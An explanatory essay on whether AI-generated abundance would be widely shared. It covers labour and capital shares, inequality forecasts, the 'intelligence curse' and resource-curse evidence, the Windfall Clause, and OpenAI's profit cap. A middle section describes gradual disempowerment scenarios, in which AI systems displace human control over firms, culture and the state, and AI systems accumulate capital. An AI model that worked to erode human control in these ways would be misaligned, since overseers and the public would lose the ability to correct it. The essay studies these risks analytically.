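# Who owns the wealth from AI? Criticisms of the promise of shared abundance

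## Why plenty for the economy need not mean plenty for everyone

Leaders of AI companies often predict "abundance", meaning that AI systems and robots will make goods and services so plentiful that everyone can live well, with or without a job. Their critics mostly accept that output could grow enormously, but object that someone will own the machines and that total output does not determine how much each person gets.

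Statements from 2026 show how much the promise varies. At the White House on September 29, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said the most likely long-term outcome was an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", by which he meant something more generous than universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. He said everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone at the event. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported the remarks and added that nobody has yet demonstrated a means of distribution at that scale. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Musk as saying that there will be "no poverty in the future".

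Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more conditional claim in an essay that Knight quotes. He writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could fund it, he suggests. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He favours giving citizens an ownership stake, through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute".

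The word "abundance" here covers three separate questions: who receives the income, who owns the assets that produce it, and who can change the arrangement later. In his forecast, Musk doesn't say who would pay the income or how much it would be. Amodei says it might come from taxes, but taxes of the kind he describes would leave the companies with their present owners. Altman proposes to spread ownership through a fund, but that leaves open who would run it and what would stop a later government from emptying it. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary whom Knight also quotes, thinks there are plenty of ways to redistribute the gains and that the hard part is finding the political will.

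### How output can grow tenfold and wages not at all

Economists divide total income into a labour share, which goes to workers as pay, and a capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. In economics, "rent" includes any income from controlling something scarce, beyond what was needed to produce it. For example, a firm with the only licence to sell a drug earns rent. "Labour-replacing AI" means AI, including robots, that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people.

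How much such AI would lower the labour share depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase the capital they use per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), labour becomes 10% more expensive compared with machinery, and firms then give each worker 20% more machinery, so the elasticity is about 2.

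As machines accumulate, their owners' share of income grows only if this same elasticity is above 1. If it is 2, having 10% more machines per worker lowers the return on each machine, relative to wages, by about 5%. The extra machines more than make up for the lower return, so owners' income grows faster than pay. If the elasticity is 0.5, the relative return falls by about 20%, and the owners' share shrinks even though they own more machines.

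*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital has not easily replaced labour in the US economy. The essay gives the example of a person with two hands, who gains less from a third hammer than from the first two. AI that replaces labour would supply more hands as well as more hammers, so the past finding may not hold.

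Suppose AI raises an economy's output from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 50% to 5%. Owners' income rises from 50 to 950, but total wages stay at 50, so people who live on wages gain nothing. Wages can rise even when the labour share falls sharply, because total wages are the labour share multiplied by output. If the share had fallen to 30%, wages would have risen to 300, six times their original level.

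Falling prices would change the result too. If everything costs half as much, wages of 50 buy what 100 bought before. (If the 1,000 is already adjusted for inflation, it includes the average fall in prices, and all that still matters is how the prices of what workers buy compare with that average.) But prices need not fall evenly. If workers spend half their pay on housing, whose price stays the same, while everything else becomes 90% cheaper, what they used to buy for 50 now costs 27.5, and their wages buy about 1.8 times as much as before. If housing doubles in price instead, the same purchases cost 52.5, and workers are slightly worse off even though the economy is ten times the size. Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would bid up the price of ordinary houses, though the rich might well bid up the price of beaches.

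Competition turns lower costs into lower prices. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in November that continued competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also described an alternative in which a handful of companies win and their owners collect the gains. In that case, part of the 950 is rent.

If everyone owned an equal share of the capital and earned an equal wage, everyone's income would rise tenfold and the collapse of the labour share would hardly matter. But actual ownership is far from equal. The poorer half of American households held 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). In the example, a group with 1.1% of the capital would receive about 10 of the 950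 in capital income.

The state can also tax the owners and pay the proceeds to wage earners. If the tax does not shrink output, the sums are as follows.

| Tax on owners' income of 950 | Wage earners receive | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 |
| 10% | 145 | 855 |
| About 47% | 500 | 500 |

A modest tax nearly triples workers' income, but restoring the half of total income they used to receive takes a very heavy tax. People who disagree about whether redistribution would be easy are often thinking of different rows of this table.

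### Would inequality grow without limit?

Trammell and Patel make the most developed case that AI would increase inequality. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to increase through the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when machines need workers, accumulating capital lowers the returns on it and raises wages. If AI replaced labour, they argue, this would stop. Robots would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to owners of capital would rise towards 100%.

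Income would then be as unequal as wealth. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They argue that shares are the better guide to an automated economy, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which aren't used to make robots or computers. If everyone paid the same tax rate, had no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

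They do not expect it to settle, because some people save more than others and some earn higher returns. Large investors can buy into private firms that small investors cannot, and such firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Even small differences in returns compound: if one fortune starts at ten times the size of another and grows by 12% a year while the smaller grows by 10%, it will be about 61 times as large after a century.

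The smaller fortune has grown almost 14,000-fold, so its owner is poor only compared with the owner of the larger one. The people in real danger start with no wealth to compound. By Trammell and Patel's count, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share a long way but denies that it would reach 100%. That would happen only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital piled up forever without its return falling below what savers demand. Fast progress works against endless accumulation, because each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete and investors need compensation for the loss. He sketches a middle case in which the capital share rises to 50%, 60% or even 70% and stops. That seems the safer assumption for any period in which people still do some work that machines do not.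 In that case, what happens to wages depends on how much output grows.

The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because owners can send new investment elsewhere. They calculate that if two countries start with equal capital and new investment is redirected to the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Albrecht replies that as long as workers still need equipment, a tax on capital lowers their pay.

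Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects at a different point. He grants that the conclusion follows from the premises and thinks several premises are missing from the page. The argument openly assumes full replacement of labour, higher returns for larger fortunes, a stable world in which wealth passes to heirs, and little redistribution. He finds that it also needs the following:

- Humanity survives alongside AI of this power, and thrives.
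- People, and not AI systems, go on owning most of the capital.
- People keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly, though AI outthinks them.
- Property claims hold forever, at any scale.
- For the tax remedy, a human government exists that can make the owners pay.

Permanent respect for property looks the most doubtful of these assumptions. States have expropriated owners many times with far less at stake, and an owner who cannot defend a claim depends on whoever commands the force. Continued human ownership is also doubtful, because if AI systems may hold property and are the best investors, they will end up with most of it. If either assumption fails, so does the forecast of endless inequality among human owners. This should not reassure people without assets, who would then depend on whoever had taken control.

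Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote the "intelligence curse" argument that states and firms would lose their reasons to invest in people, points out that abundance would still have to be allocated, because even a vast output is finite. Scott Alexander, replying to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, suggests that a rich enough society might let the poor "live like kings" on a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity. The figures in the table above support his arithmetic. He also thinks it fairly likely that governments would step in, because voters who reject wealth taxes while the economy needs capitalists might feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

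That reply depends on voters still having a government that can tax the owners. It also works best inside a rich country. Poor countries have been catching up by combining cheap labour with imported equipment, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end that. Musk's promise was to everyone in the world, and an American tax paid out to Americans would not fulfil it.

### Where the figures stand in late 2026

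American workers' share of national income is at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A second official measure, which divides a sector's labour compensation by its output, was also at a record low in the second quarter, at 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The two measures use different definitions, so the difference between these figures does not show a fall between quarters.

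Neither number means that workers earn less than before, but profits have grown faster than pay. International Business Times reported a third-quarter rise of 23.4% in domestic corporate profits before tax.

Share ownership is lopsided by every measure, though the figures differ. Drawing on the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey, Barr said that families between the middle and the top tenth of the wealth distribution hold only 17% of publicly traded shares by value (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The bottom half owns almost none, so the top tenth holds roughly four fifths. Excluding retirement accounts, the top tenth holds 88% (Liverance, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*, 2026). Only 19% of families own shares directly, and their typical holding is $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026).

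AI is probably not the main cause of these numbers, because the changes began well before today's AI. According to Barr, the labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) were already studying automation as a possible cause of a falling labour share and rising wealth inequality over the previous forty years. Barr also said that research offers two explanations besides technology, fewer competitors in some industries and weaker bargaining power for workers, and that part of the fall comes from how statisticians assign income to labour and capital.

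Workers have not lost jobs on the scale that a large AI effect would suggest. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, July 2026) found little evidence of job displacement across the economy, with some signs that young people in certain occupations were finding it harder to get started. The labour share has fallen particularly steeply over the past year, and AI may have contributed. The ownership figures are less useful for explaining that decline than for showing which households would collect AI profits if those profits grow as predicted and nothing else changes.

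## Would governments and firms still invest in people they do not need?

A tax on the owners of AI could make everyone better off, but only if a government has a reason to levy it and spend the money on its people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that labour-replacing AI would remove most of the reasons governments and firms now have for investing in ordinary people. Their argument runs as follows:

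1. Powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and large bureaucracies, invest in people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten an actor's hold on power, by voting or by revolt.
2. Once AI has replaced their labour, people bring in very little tax or profit.
3. Automated administration, surveillance and force make people less of a threat.
4. So investment in people falls, even if output soars.

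Drago and Laine think governments and companies invest in people because they benefit from it, and hardly at all out of kindness. A state that depends on taxes gains when its people earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and roads and to run honest courts. Companies in Silicon Valley offer free meals and do their employees' laundry because a rival might otherwise hire them away.

After full automation, a government would raise money by taxing companies that make or use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of state revenue among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. Drago and Laine say that if revenue in other rich countries starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, the curse has begun.

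One common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that somebody has to pay the teacher, and neither a state with no use for educated workers nor parents without wages would do it. Another objection is that companies need customers. They answer that companies can trade with each other and with the very rich, who might want to colonise Mars, and that land, energy and robots would stay valuable. Such an economy seems possible in principle. The reply about teachers is weaker because it relies on the assumption that states fund schools mainly to raise future revenue. Voters also demand schools for their children, so the strength of that reply depends a lot on whether votes would still count.

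### What oil states did with their money

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from rents on a resource such as oil and taxes its people's work very little. Many such states serve their citizens worse than comparable countries do, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is a poor test because untapped minerals produce no income, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames a long history of conflict and instability.

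Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were desperately poor autocracies in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per head. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Child deaths normally include infant deaths, so Equatorial Guinea's child mortality would be at least as high. Oman was already exporting oil in 1971 and Equatorial Guinea was not, so the rulers' choices may not explain the whole gap.

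Drago and Laine take the comparison from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), which tries to explain why some oil states are generous. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to share the money within a small circle by default, because welfare brings in little revenue and educated citizens may demand a say. Rulers share it more widely when an organised mass movement tries to take over the central government, as happened in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Oil money lets them pay for both soldiers and clinics. Eibl and Hertog expect no such effect from brief protests, or from separatist revolts, because better clinics won't satisfy people who want their own country.

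They tested this on countries around the world. In the 15 years after such a threat began, oil-rich countries that faced one had less inequality in health care and education than those that didn't, and their secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher. The results for primary schools were mixed. On the whole, this supports Drago and Laine's first premise, because the rulers spent money on people who could overthrow them.

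Drago and Laine doubt that autocracies rich in AI would follow Oman. The rulers would still gain by spending less on people, and could go back to repression once the danger had passed. AI surveillance could also detect nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. Eibl and Hertog, however, argue that welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. But if surveillance stopped people from rallying, it would remove that protection too.

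Norway escaped the resource curse without a revolt. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the finance ministry, points out that by the time Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service, working courts and a watchful press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, but Norway faced a much milder version of the problem because its people kept working and paying taxes, and the state still needed them to.

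### Is there a resource curse at all?

Scholars have argued about this for years, mostly over the narrower question of whether oil makes an autocracy less likely to become a democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies compared different countries over fairly short periods. Bad government may itself cause oil dependence, by keeping a country from building other industries. They used data going back to 1800, with methods that allow for lasting differences between countries, and found no systematic tendency for resource reliance to make countries less democratic. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they counted 45 as either helped or unaffected.

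Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that this held only until the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept most of the rents from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry and began collecting the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as fast. Andersen and Ross also rejected the count of 53 states because it had no comparison group. The oil states had become slightly more democratic over time, but countries without oil had democratised much more.

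Lall later found the same pattern as Andersen and Ross after using statistical methods to fill gaps in the data. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. This is what one would expect if dependence on oil money was the problem. AI offers no similar prospect of relief because, unlike oil, it doesn't run out.

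Oil has probably helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but this does not show that it undermines existing democracies. The evidence on health and schooling, which is closer to what Drago and Laine claim, is less clear. Most studies find that resource rents worsen these outcomes, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many of them compare oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil raises national income quickly, so a newly rich oil state looks bad next to a country that became rich over generations. A few studies that avoid this comparison find that resources improve human development.

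On Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to hold back democracy once governments, instead of foreign companies, collected the rents. Private companies now hold most of the rents from AI, so the curse would affect states as Drago and Laine describe only if governments came to live on taxes from those companies. That could happen, but the companies might also keep most of the money. The state would then be short of funds, and it would be the companies' owners who did not need the public.

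### People who do not work already receive support

Rich democracies already spend a great deal on people who pay little or no tax. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that ordinary welfare policy would work perfectly well in an economy full of AI. He notes that Americans go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year, and that countries already know how to support people through this with unemployment benefits, child allowances and public health care. His editor, John Thomason, adds in an introduction that most Americans have no job at any given time, but says that whether the country will use these tools to respond to AI is "another matter entirely".

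Bruenig doubts that a few AI companies could collect enormous rents. He counts 650 models on one service that lets customers switch between them, and some of the free ones are close to the best. If he is right, AI will be cheap and the labs will earn less from it. But people whose work AI replaced would still need an income, and the owners of land and power stations could still charge for their use.

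Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, likewise observe that the old, the disabled and the destitute receive large transfers in nearly every developed country, and that "no law of nature" requires this to stop. In their account, such an arrangement sustains itself because any rich citizen who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system, funded by the others' taxes, that makes him pay. Each therefore has a reason to go along.

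Trammell and Ho also explain why transfers to the public may be fragile. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed literate workers in cities, who could then organise and strike. Without that need, transfers would depend on an understanding among the wealthy. Trammell and Ho compare this to robot owners who give money to the public only because each expects the others to do so, an arrangement that a shock or renegotiation could end. This risk is one reason some people would rather give citizens assets than an income.

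Much of today's support also depends on ties between those who pay and those who receive. Workers who pay for state pensions expect to draw one later and may have a parent who draws one now. Pensioners vote, and many of them paid in for decades. Under full automation, most of the tax would come from AI companies and their owners, and the owners would not need a state pension.

On the other hand, most voters would be receiving support, and a modest tax on a much larger output might be enough to pay for it, as in the earlier example of the tenfold economy. The transfers could therefore continue without those personal ties if elections still decided what the government does.

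Drago and Laine count votes among the reasons for investing in people, so the treatment of the elderly is consistent with their argument. Support for severely disabled people, who are too few to swing many elections, is harder for them to explain. It suggests that they underrate moral conviction and habit. But every welfare state so far has needed its citizens' work, taxes or military service, so nobody knows how much support conviction and habit would sustain without that need.

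### When even the owners lose control

In Drago and Laine's argument, the people who own the AI do very well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the owners might also lose control eventually, even if no AI system plans to seize power. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step.

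Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people influence economies and governments. Explicit control is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. Implicit control comes from society's need for human participation. The economy supplies coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers have money to buy it because they too do useful work. Governments need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control has more influence than elections or boycotts, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

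AI could weaken it in all three areas:

- **The economy.** Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that have people check each one, so owners delegate more and more. People might stay rich and merely have less say. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.
- **Culture.** An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out along with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however badly its followers fared.
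- **The state.** Politicians rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is. Elections continue but decide less, and an automated police force can stop a protest before it starts.

A loss in one area can cause losses in the others. A company can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the changes it wins can then make it richer. Fixing one problem can also create another. If the state taxes AI and supports everyone, people no longer go hungry, but they depend on a state that doesn't need them. Any plan to share the wealth through taxes faces this problem.

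*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example of how owners might lose control. A company's board overrules its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. The board would probably not overrule it again. The shareholders would still own the company and receive its dividends, but they would no longer be running it.

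Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose power, but he doesn't see how those who own capital or control AI would lose theirs as long as AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people in charge of it want. Wages would disappear, but the income from capital would go to human owners, and AI could invest it for them. The heads of leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

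In a reply below the post, Kulveit says that AI in large institutions would serve the institution rather than its nominal head. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though the King has little say over them. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their powers peacefully, since Charles I was executed first. Kulveit also argues that property and taxation depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. When Davidson asks why, a participant answering for Kulveit says that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

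Davidson's argument is more convincing about the people at the very top, who would foresee the threat and could act on it. The point about savings is stronger for everyone else, including small shareholders, whose assets would keep their value only as far as the state was willing to protect them. People without assets lose out on either view. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while people still did work that mattered, employers and governments would still need them.

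### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine don't think better laws alone would remain effective, because the people who make and enforce them would face the same incentives. They also want to change the technology, and they group their proposals for doing so under "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize".

Diffusing AI means spreading it widely, in forms that make people more productive rather than replace them. Drago and Laine want cheap models that a small business can train on its own knowledge, hardware that people can run at home, and AI agents that each work for one person and earn that person an income. They would bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They admit that people will not stay competitive forever. In 2025 they wrote that they expected at least a few years in which people working with AI would outperform AI alone, and they want to extend that period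 to give more people time to acquire a stake in the AI economy. This part of the plan is weak, because a company that can save money by replacing its staff has little reason to wait.

Democratizing means strengthening elected government while voters still have bargaining power. Their proposals include campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check an executive that uses AI. They also want governments to prepare ways of sharing the gains before anyone needs them, such as a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

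The "avert" part deals with the plan's main difficulty, which is that wide access to powerful AI also helps people who would misuse it, for instance to engineer a pandemic. Drago and Laine acknowledge this, and expect that a disaster, or even the fear of one, would lead governments to confine AI to a few hands, the outcome they most want to prevent. They propose making society harder to attack so that nobody needs to restrict the technology. They ask governments to fund crash programmes, modelled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines, to screen DNA orders, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, put germ-killing lights in ventilation systems, and develop AI that rewrites insecure software.

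These defences would have to be in place before the most dangerous capabilities spread, and some are far behind. When Drago and Laine wrote, screening of DNA orders was voluntary and covered mostly known pathogens. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the defences come late, governments will have to choose between restricting access, which concentrates control of AI, and accepting a higher risk of catastrophe.

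## Can a company bind itself to share?

If AI weakens the incentives that now lead governments and firms to share, a promise made today will be worth little later unless someone can enforce it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a contract of the same name that is meant to be enforceable. An AI firm would agree in advance to give away part of any profits that are huge relative to the world economy. It would sign while such profits are still unlikely, so the promise would cost it little.

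What the firm owes each year depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest these rates as an illustration:

| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

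As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The report's example is a firm that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of the profit.

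In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% rate. Apple's profit, about 0.06% of gross world product, was too small. The 1% bracket is meant partly to get a firm used to paying. A firm that has already paid small sums would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

Shared equally among 10 billion people, $488 billion comes to about $49 each a year. If the firm's profit were 10% of gross world product, each person would get about $485 a year. At these rates the clause could help the very poor a great deal, but it could not replace most people's wages unless AI firms earned a large part of the world's income.

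### Why a firm would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise costs the firm about $649 million on the day it signs. That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, when it was the largest corporate donor.

In return, the firm might find it easier to hire researchers who want their work to benefit the public, and governments might be slower to tax or seize its profits. Fear of seizure has prompted such an offer before. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw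 attention to the size of the profits.

Directors must act in the company's interest, which raises doubts about whether they could lawfully give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts in Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, mostly defer to directors about donations but expect the amounts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the tax rules, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay in 2005, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth. The comparison seems sound, though a court would be ruling on a new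 kind of contract.

### Why it might break the promise later

The cost of the promise grows as the windfall approaches. On the same assumptions, the promise that cost $649 million in 2019 costs about $4.9 trillion in the year the first payment falls due, roughly 7,500 times as much. A firm could then rationally spend almost the whole sum on getting out of the contract, while the people who wrote it would have had to close every loophole decades earlier on an ordinary legal budget. But spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, so even a trillion dollars would not guarantee that the firm wins.

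O'Keefe and colleagues propose that each firm sign its contract with a "distributor", a body that receives the money and passes it on. A single distributor would have a strong reason to sue, whereas billions of people each owed a few dollars would struggle to organise. The contract could also make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

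The distributor might win its case and still recover very little. If a firm under English law breaks the contract before any windfall arrives, for instance by selling its most promising technology, the distributor has lost only a chance of future payments. A court would try to value that chance, and would award nothing if it thought a windfall was "remote speculation". It could instead order the firm to carry out the contract, but English courts tend to refuse this when they consider money an adequate remedy. They also refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

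For these reasons, a firm can save money by breaking its promise. Suppose a firm owes $488 billion, sees a 60% chance that a court will make it pay in full, and expects to spend $10 billion on the case. Breaking the contract costs it about $303 billion on average, which is $185 billion less than keeping it. At that legal cost, keeping the promise is cheaper only if the chance of being made to pay is above about 98%. This leaves out damage to the firm's reputation. The 60% is also probably too low for a firm that has already reported the profits, because no judge could then call them speculative. The danger is greater earlier, when insiders can foresee a windfall that a court can't.

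O'Keefe and colleagues don't think a firm would gain by selling its technology to escape its promise, because the sale price would count as profit. That is true if the buyer pays full value. But shareholders who recognised the technology's value before others did could have the firm sell it cheaply to a second company, take that company's shares as payment, and collect the windfall there. A contract that promised shares instead of cash would be harder to escape. English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over shares when nobody can buy them elsewhere, and if the firm issued the shares at signing, the distributor would already own them when the profits came.

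Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that even a clause the firm obeyed might give its managers too much power. If a chief executive owns 10% of a firm that must give away half its profits, the clause cuts his share of the profits from 10% to 5%. But if he can choose the recipients, he also directs another 50% to causes he favours. An executive with political ambitions might then race harder to build advanced AI first, and fear a rival's victory more. O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches for distributing the money use separate bodies, which would limit the executive's control over it. Larks expects managers to have a large say in how such a body is set up, and would prefer all firms to agree on the same recipients in advance.

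The mathematical model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points the other way. Each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety sets the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms give up less safety. In the paper's standard case, with two firms, the risk of disaster is about 23% without a clause and zero if both firms pledge the entire windfall. Signing makes both firms better off on average, provided they regard the donations as no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster.

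Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want weaker terms. But under their equations, a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing from the clause, and would rather be without it unless it values the donations as highly as its own profits. In the two-firm case, the leader is that far ahead slightly more than half the time. The model also assumes that every competitor signs and that the winner pays, so it doesn't show whether a court could make a reluctant winner pay.

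### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had signed a Windfall Clause or anything similar and backed it with a legally binding trust. OpenAI, which helped fund O'Keefe and colleagues' report, had a related arrangement. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI announced that it would cap returns to investors and employees and give anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in.

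OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later funding rounds. But *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times within a decade.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake then worth about $130 billion. It would receive more shares if the company reached a certain valuation.

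On a hostile reading, OpenAI dropped its promise just as the promise was becoming valuable. The Foundation's stake of about 26% implies that the whole company was worth some $500 billion. Anyone who had invested when it was worth $5 billion, and whose share had not shrunk since, would have just reached 100 times their money. A friendlier reading is that the nonprofit exchanged a claim that might never have paid anything for an asset it could use straight away.

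Which reading is right depends on how much the company ends up being worth. Suppose the caps of all the investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, and the Foundation receives no extra shares. If the company ends up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the cap and now gets $130 billion. If it ends up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $9 trillion and now gets $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements if the company is worth about $1.35 trillion. Predictions of abundance concern very large outcomes, and in those the nonprofit gave up most of its claim.

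### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had also petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition as resting on "serious misconceptions".

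Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware required that the nonprofit alone appoint the company's directors and that it be able to remove them. On matters of safety and security, those directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.

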